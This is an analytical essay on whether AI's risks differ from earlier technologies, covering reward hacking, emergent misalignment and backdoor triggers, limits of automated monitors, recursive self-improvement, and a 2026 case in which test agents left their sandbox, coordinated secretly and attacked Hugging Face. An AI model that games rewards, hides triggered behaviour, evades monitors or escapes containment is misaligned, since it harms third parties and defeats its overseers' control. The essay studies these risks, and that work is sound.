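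Alan Turing replied a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He took up the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise" and answered that machines surprised him all the time. His reasons were unimpressive. He calculated hurriedly, assumed that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, and then forgot the assumption. A commentary from the University of Birmingham calls it peculiar to replace Lovelace's question, whether a machine can originate anything, with whether it can surprise Turing. That criticism seems fair, at least about this argument.

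Turing pointed out that a person can know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it, though people tend to assume otherwise. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones. Someone who had the program could have worked out the replies with enough patience, so the example shows only that a short program can be unpredictable to a person who sees just its inputs and replies.

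Turing's most important argument was about learning. He estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He suggested instead building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. If so, rewarding one of them doesn't mean the teacher chose it over the others.

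In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. But he didn't explain how or why a machine would do this.

### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, who had predicted mass unemployment from automation, offered an explanation nine years later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers. The programmer gave it factors to consider, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move, and a numerical weight for each. From time to time the program reviewed the record of past games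 and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

Losing at checkers harms nobody, so Wiener's argument needed two more steps. The first was that a machine may learn a goal that differs from its makers' purpose. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so a machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

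In the second step of his argument, Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but said they may do so long after it has finished its task. They could then have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his limbs. Wiener concluded that if we can't intervene in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want.

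Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of this kind, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that newspapers were presenting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage from Samuel's reply, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, its output contains only what people put in.

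The two men agreed on the facts. Samuel's own 1959 paper on checkers reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. He was also right that his program had no will and that each move followed from his rules and the games it had played.

But Wiener's argument doesn't need the machine to have a will. In the stories he used, such as "The Monkey's Paw", magic ruins people by granting their wishes exactly as they word them. Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed with his phrase about derived intentions. A machine told to win a war game could follow its programmer's rules and derive from that goal a subsidiary intention to sacrifice the country. The harm would be the same even if the intention was really the programmer's own. AI researchers now call this sort of failure *misalignment*. As *The sociolinguistic foundations of language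 modeling* explains, a system can be misaligned even when it achieves its goal, if it does so in a way that has bad or unforeseen consequences.

Some of Wiener's examples are weaker. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. An owner could do the same with ordinary machinery and a bad sales forecast. The checkers program could only move pieces on a board. For Wiener's disaster to happen, people would have to connect a learning machine to something dangerous and leave themselves no time to intervene. Wiener more or less agreed. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he told an interviewer that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", which is close to Samuel's view that the fault lies with people.

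Samuel thought history had proved him right. In comments drafted for an editor, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). Computers had done much more good than harm by then. But programmers had written almost all the software in use in 1981 line by line, and hardly any of it learned. Two decades of experience with that software were good evidence about computers, but very weak evidence about the learning machines Wiener had in mind.

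### What does training change?

When people write software by hand, uncertainty about what it will do comes from human error. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), by a columnist who learned to program more than forty years ago, describes programming as imagining what the computer will do, finding that it did something else, and looking for the mistake in one's own instructions. Such a mistake, called a *bug*, may take weeks to find, but someone wrote the faulty instruction, and it can be corrected.

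Developers who train a system choose its general structure, the examples it will learn from, and an *objective*, which is a rule for scoring its outputs. For a chatbot, the first objective is usually to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Later objectives reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Training then adjusts the system's internal numbers, or weights, to raise its score, so nobody writes the behaviour itself. Samuel could at least read his program's weights, because there were only a few dozen and he had chosen what each one stood for, but the weights in a modern system have no such labels.

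A trained system can therefore do something its makers don't want even though the code has no bug. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The software worked as written, but the researchers had rewarded points when they wanted the program to finish the race, which is the same kind of mistake as in Wiener's war game.

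Even a good objective can fail to determine how a program will behave. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training did not distinguish between the two goals.

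This is Turing's point about the many satisfactory solutions, which multiply quickly. Suppose training fixes how a system responds to every situation in the examples, but the examples leave out 20 situations in which the system could do one of two things. The system could then behave in 2^20, or about a million, different ways, all with identical scores in training. Training doesn't pick among them at random. Most systems respond sensibly to most new situations, and people wouldn't pay for chatbots if they didn't. But developers have to find out what the system will do by testing it, and they can't test every situation.

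Odd behaviour by an AI system can still result from a person's instructions. For about a day in May 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the *system prompt*, the written instructions that go to the chatbot along with every question. Prospect treats the episode as a reminder of how abnormal AI is. If xAI's explanation is right, however, the case fits Samuel's account well, because the machine followed a bad instruction from a person and the company fixed the problem by changing the text.

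### Did new abilities appear without warning?

The word "emergent" first became popular in debates about what large language models could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. In one example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no additions right, but accuracy rose sharply once the models passed a certain size. This seemed to mean that a developer could make a model bigger and get abilities that nobody could have predicted from the trend in smaller models.

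*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will get 8% of its answers right (0.6^5). At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%, so steady improvement on each digit produces a sharp rise in the test score. On one large collection of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

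Neither side has turned out to be wholly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until the model became good enough at predicting text, even with smoother scoring rules. Researchers can now often forecast a model's average performance, but they still find it hard to predict when it will become good at a particular task. Developers also deliberately train models for skills such as mathematics and programming, so few people still expect abilities to appear simply because a model is bigger.

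Schaeffer's argument is less comforting than it sounds, because users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. People could have predicted the improvement if they had chosen the right measure in advance, but most hadn't. The dispute was also about what a model can do when asked, not whether it will do things nobody asked for.

### Bad behaviour that nobody trained for

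A 2025 experiment provides a much better example of unforeseen behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, extra training on 6,000 short programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with some code, and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics, politics or AI.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders as dinner guests or suggested dangerous activities to someone who said they were bored. On eight questions that the researchers picked partly because they brought out this behaviour, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions, chosen before the researchers saw the results, the rate was about 6%, which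 is a fairer guide to how common the behaviour was. In a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers found rates as high as 50% in some newer models.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on other examples to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the code itself wasn't enough. The model seems to have learned something like "give people harmful help without telling them" and applied it well beyond programming. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger word appeared. It gave the disturbing answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the word would have found nothing wrong.

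Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. This is good evidence that the effect wasn't obvious, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted it, because people can be surprised by a result they wouldn't have ruled out, and the survey didn't ask anyone to forecast the results from scratch.

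Researchers have since explained part of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity inside OpenAI's models that grew stronger after this sort of training. One was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It looks as though the original training had taught the model to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, and the bad code made it more likely to act like a villain. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the problem.

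The effect may also be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any of the narrow training. They used these recordings to predict how well aligned its answers would be after the training. This is encouraging for catching such problems early, though it is much easier to look for an effect once somebody has discovered it. The researchers also tried to avoid the broad misalignment by changing how the learning rate varied during training, but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better.

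Samuel could rightly say that people had put all of this in, since some wrote the villains' lines and others supplied the bad code. But another experiment suggests that knowing this would be little help to a developer. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers had a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code produce lists of numbers. They threw out any list containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. The cause was in the training data, but an engineer could have read every line of it without seeing anything wrong.

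### The attack on Hugging Face

These experiments took place in laboratories, and the models only produced text. In July 2026, AI systems did something comparable on the open internet. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

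METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its own brief investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

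Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on another company, so this behaviour was unforeseen by any reasonable definition. It also closely resembles what Wiener described in 1960. The agents pursued their goal of doing well on a test in a way that their makers would have forbidden. OpenAI did not understand what had happened until a week after the attack was over, and this kind of delay was what worried Wiener most.

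However, agents that run on the same model share the same training, so if one is inclined to join in, many others probably are too. We may therefore learn little more about the model from seven hundred participants than from seven, although seven hundred could do more damage. Statements about what the agents were trying to do are also inferences from their actions and written reasoning, and researchers have often found that a model's written reasoning leaves out things that influenced its answer.

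### Were these only failures of containment?

Many people would describe the incident in more ordinary terms. OpenAI trained its agents to break into computers and told them to do so in a test. The barrier around the test failed, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice. On this view, the agents were not rebelling, because they did what they had been trained to do, and the fault lay with the people who failed to contain them. The lesson would be to build better barriers and test them before use. Samuel's complaint about blaming the computer for human failings would apply here too.

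Ordinary software, which nobody trains, has also done expensive things that nobody wanted, faster than people could react. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital updated its software but missed one of its eight servers, where some old code became active again. The firm sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The journalist Derek Thompson regards emergent risks as a reason to call AI abnormal. In their newer Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply by citing computer worms, which were also unprecedented when they appeared.

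Living things are a closer precedent for AI behaviour that nobody programmed. Breeders, like people who train AI, choose which results to keep without designing the behaviour directly. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybees to Brazil to breed bees that would make more honey in a tropical climate. The next year 26 swarms escaped after someone removed the screens that kept the queens inside their hives. The escaped bees interbred with local bees, and their fiercely defensive descendants spread through most of Latin America and reached Texas in 1990.

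The deflationary reading is right that unforeseen behaviour didn't begin with AI, and that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better isolation and monitoring. It explains emergent misalignment less well, because no barrier failed in that experiment. The researchers trained a model on a narrow task, and its behaviour changed broadly in ways that experts found highly surprising. Better testing would help here too, but testers need some idea of what to look for, and the model with the trigger word would have passed most tests.

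The precedents are also less reassuring than people who cite them may intend. Kerr knew that African bees were defensive, so he could have predicted roughly what would happen if they got out. Bees also have a limited range of behaviour, whereas an agent that can write software and send messages can try many more things, including ones its makers haven't considered. But Kerr couldn't call back the swarms. OpenAI has a great advantage over him because it can switch off agents running on its own computers, provided it knows they are doing something wrong.

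## Are AI's other risks new in kind, or only in degree?

People who think AI is unlike earlier technologies usually name four differences besides its unforeseen behaviour. AI may help build its own successors, and anyone with a copy of a system can make more. It may also replace the people who used to notice mistakes, and its first serious failure may be impossible to repair. Narayanan and Kapoor have given the fullest argument that AI will nevertheless follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

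### Why might AI be a normal technology?

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean "minor". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean "predictable" either. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while many dangers that people thought imminent, such as AI manipulation of elections, hadn't appeared. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer objects that a change on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. That is a reasonable complaint about the word, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how fast AI's effects will arrive and who will control them, so it doesn't depend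 on the effects being small.

In their claim about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is turning those methods into products. *Diffusion* is the spread of those products through society, including changes in how people and organisations work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve quickly, but they think the other two stages will take decades and that most of the benefits and harms come only during those stages.

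Safety concerns slow these stages wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The American company Epic offered hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to stay wary of software that can fail like this. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

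Developers also learn more slowly when practice is dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to make them safe enough for easy roads before they could collect data on harder ones.

Even without safety problems, organisations change slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Older factories had one steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with electric power and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory as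 a production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by Narayanan, argues that this kind of adaptation to AI has not really started, even among programmers.

Electrification is a good precedent for slow gains in productivity, but its harms came quickly. Overhead wires were killing people in New York in the 1880s, long before anyone knew how to lay out a factory for electric power.

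The other half of the normal-technology case is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because people would approve everything without looking, or competitors with fewer checks would win. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect firms to do this mostly out of self-interest, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

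They also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that misunderstands its instructions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

### What do the critics reply?

The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users. A hospital that wanted a sepsis program had to hold meetings, pay for the software and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type in a treatment plan. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

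Figures like these count everyone who uses AI at all. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used AI that generates text or images, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In 2026, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after its release. But the share of US firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI.

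That would still be much faster than electrification, since electric motors didn't supply half the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920. But the comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user if a few employees ask a chatbot for help, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors.

The project's main disagreement is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which in turn speed up development further. In 2025 the project expected this to begin within two to ten years. The companies that build AI can use their own models at once, without approval from a hospital board or a regulator, so slow diffusion elsewhere would not slow them down.

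Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so faster progress inside the laboratories doesn't matter directly. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because it came out of an internal test.

Derek Thompson takes a position between the two in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He says much of the economic evidence fits the normal view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thinks AI's dangers are unusual because they can emerge without even its developers knowing. If AI does start to improve itself, he adds, cars will be a poor comparison, because no car ever improved itself.

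Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, conceding that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A criminal with a new model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or pass a safety inspection. They had already treated misuse separately in 2025, so this is partly a clarification. But it means that the fact that electrification took 40 years is no reason to expect AI's dangers to arrive slowly.

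Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. For years, programs have been far better at finding security flaws in software than any unaided person. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids, which often lack good security staff, are at real risk, and they favour strengthening such defences over restricting AI.

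### Can AI speed up its own development?

In 1965, I.J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

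Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow. A better designer may face harder design problems, so each improvement could be smaller than the last. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off, on average, fewer than one other, and grows if it sets off more than one.

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the calculation, each improvement in AI would currently lead to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. If researchers made AI 10% better, a ratio of one fifth would produce a further gain of 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total approaching 12.5%. If the ratio were 1, each gain would produce another just as large, and progress would continue without further help from people. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September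 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

The French uranium experiment of 1940 is a reason not to treat these estimates as final, because engineers soon sustained a chain reaction by changing the conditions. Naam himself says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

AI companies have started to measure how much of their research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next and highest level of the scale, AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached that level. Anthropic based these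 figures on its internal records and used its own models to make the ratings.

Narayanan warns against reading too much into the rise. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. In research, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI may make this worse, because scientists who all consult similar models may pursue similar ideas.

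The arithmetic supports his view for now. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). But it would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. A steady rise in AI's share could therefore make little difference for years and then a great deal, unless something else limits the pace, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce computer chips.

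This also shows why the two sides partly misunderstand each other about suddenness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous and dangerously steep.

They disagree more about limits outside the laboratory. The project thinks very capable AI could remove many of them, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Technologik suspects in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that these barriers will be harder for better AI to remove than people assume. If a drug takes five years to show its effects, its clinical trial can't finish in one year, however clever the trial's designer is.

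Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, so the loop isn't new, but people have always been a necessary part of it, choosing what to build and understanding roughly how it worked. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. In September he added that full self-improvement, with people out of the loop, is the point at which human control could fail, and suggested that governments regulate this process rather than limit computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

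Some of the best-known people on both sides agree that full self-improvement would be a new kind of danger, but they disagree about whether it is near. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives it a 60% chance by 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and adds that they might not.

### Does copying make AI more like a disease?

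A company that has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies the same day, whereas training another experienced surgeon takes decades. The AI Futures Project argues that AI would be dangerous even if it never surpassed the brightest people, because companies could make as many copies as they wanted and each would work many times faster than a person.

Pathogens are the closest precedent for something that multiplies without being manufactured. An H1N1 influenza virus that had disappeared in 1957 came back almost unchanged in 1977, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, a virus released by mistake circulated around the world until 2009. Computer worms multiply even faster, but they can do only the few things they were programmed to do.

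Copies of an AI agent would have all the original's skills and can work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had started those agents itself, so the incident is some evidence of what many copies can do together and very little evidence of whether they would spread on their own.

Copying also makes failures more alike. A trick that fools one employee in a hundred would fool about 300 people at a company of 30,000. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform. If they are copies of one model in similar situations, the same trick might work on nearly all of them or on nearly none. Microsoft Windows users had a similar problem in the 2000s, when a worm that could infect one machine could infect millions.

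Defenders benefit from copying too. A developer that finds a flaw can correct every copy it controls, while doctors have to vaccinate people one at a time. A large AI system also needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so an escaped copy couldn't run on an ordinary laptop the way a computer worm could. It would need more powerful computers, whose owners might notice it.

That protection is weaker than the one we have against nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They argue that restrictions therefore won't work for long. The same facts also suggest that a dangerous ability, once developed, would be very hard to take back.

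### Who will notice the mistakes?

People corrected many of the mistakes of earlier technologies because outsiders with no stake in the products noticed them. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, linked thalidomide to birth defects, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that CFCs, then used in refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. If AI takes over the work of doctors, inspectors and scientists, it will also take over much of the work of noticing such mistakes.

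Automated trading is a small-scale precedent. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Programs were selling to one another too quickly for anyone to follow. A five-second automatic pause in a Chicago futures market helped to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then extended the use of such pauses, known as circuit breakers.

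Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash as evidence that people can regulate automation as new dangers appear. They make a similar point about nuclear reactors, where machines handle what is too fast for people and operators keep overall control. But in the Flash Crash, programs had replaced people only in buying and selling. People could still see that something was wrong when a large company's shares traded for a penny. An AI system that also judged whether prices were reasonable would replace the human check that made the correction possible.

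Anthropic reports that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor checked each one before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work every week for further automatic review, and passes about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, to people.

Nobody could read a billion decisions, so this is a sensible use of limited attention. Its safety depends on how well the monitors choose the 50. We can't judge this from the low rate of blocking, because a monitor would block few actions if the agents behaved well or if it missed most of their bad behaviour.

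The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. In ordinary computer security, people assume they know which programs they can trust. An intelligence agency also has to worry that some of its own staff are working for the enemy, and good passwords don't protect against that. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend should work well against a system that makes unintentional errors, but they would work less well if the monitoring system had the same fault it was looking for.

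Narayanan thinks that people will keep a role because some of the work between tasks is too hard to specify, and that this human bottleneck is good for safety. He may be right, but firms have a strong incentive to remove bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage this, and the history of self-driving cars gives their view some support. Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo, and neither still runs its own robotaxi fleet, while Waymo leads the industry.

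But they also admit that the market didn't work like this for social media. Everyone can see when a car crashes, while researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. Thalidomide and leaded petrol differed in the same way. Companies will probably employ people to catch the errors that customers can trace back to them, but they have much less reason to pay people to look for slow or scattered harm.

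### Could the first serious failure be impossible to repair?

The AI Futures Project thinks we may get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". If AI systems took control from people and could keep it, nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake.

Humanity has lived with a danger like this since the early nuclear age. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a war with only five, and reported the alert as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. If he and his superiors had trusted the warning, the first serious failure of that system might have killed hundreds of millions of people.

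AI is therefore not the first technology that could cause a catastrophe too severe to let happen even once, but it would add two difficulties. First, missiles have no goals of their own, so preventing nuclear war mostly means influencing the people who control them, whereas a misaligned AI system could itself work against the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. Second, nobody has an equation for whether an AI system will try to take control, while physicists in the 1940s who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere could calculate how fast burning air would lose heat.

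Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out a collision. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because astronomers took the asteroid seriously while the estimate was 2% and had a reliable way to find out whether it would hit.

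Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument, the one about paperclips, is that an AI system must prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If so, we should see many minor failures before a major one, and so far we have. In July 2025, after xAI updated Grok, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project rightly uses this to show that companies don't test carefully. But Grok was only writing posts, so this was also the kind of early, repairable failure that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

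Small failures are a useful warning only if large ones have the same causes. A system that behaved well because it recognised a test, but badly once it had real power, would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help detect.

Competition could also lead people to skip the stages. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but they didn't race to build unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident mainly harms the country that has it. Chernobyl was a partial exception, since its fallout reached much of Europe. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission because armed forces have the strongest reasons to use a system before they fully trust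 it, and the Pentagon buys AI from the same companies as everyone else.

### Which observations would favour each side?

Some often-cited evidence does little to settle the dispute. Ordinary economic growth and low unemployment fit the normal view, but they also fit the view of the AI Futures Project, which expects the crucial changes to begin inside a few companies. High test scores don't settle it either, since Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that methods improve quickly. The observations in the table would be more informative.

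| Question | Would favour "normal" | Would favour "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| What happens as AI leads more of AI research? | The pace of progress hardly changes, even when AI leads most tasks | Each generation of models arrives sooner or improves more than the last |
| Who trusts AI with decisions that could kill or ruin people? | Institutions test it for years before handing over control | Many hand over control within months, before regulators can respond |
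| What happens after AI makes new attacks possible? | Damage rises for a while, then falls as defenders adapt | Damage keeps rising even where defenders have equally good AI |
| Who discovers AI's mistakes? | People find them early enough to reverse the effects | People find them late, or can't understand them without help from other AI |
| Can AI far surpass experts on messy questions? | Trained teams still match it at forecasting elections | It clearly beats the best teams |

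The last row comes from a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor. They think experts already forecast political events nearly as well as possible, because so much depends on chance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best human performance so far should be the limit. If AI clearly outperformed the experts, that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability, but it wouldn't show that people were about to lose control.

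The AI Futures Project has taken more risk with its forecasts than Narayanan and Kapoor have. It will have been wrong if recursive self-improvement hasn't begun by 2035, and it complains that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when they expect AI to go beyond the world they describe. But Narayanan has predicted that there would be no sudden break in the economy even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, and that prediction could fail before 2035. AI research should provide an early test, because Anthropic plans to keep publishing its index. If Claude's share goes from 26% to 90% and Anthropic's models improve no faster than they do now, Narayanan will have been right about the job where automation has gone furthest.

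## Is ignorance of the outcome a reason for optimism?

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects and that people should go ahead with it. His post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do in the long run, and nobody can foresee what AI will do.
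2. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including human extinction.
3. Extinction seems likelier than it is, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how people would adapt.
4. The world is about to become more turbulent with or without AI, so standing still is not an option.
5. If America waits, its rivals will go ahead.
6. So America should "take the plunge".

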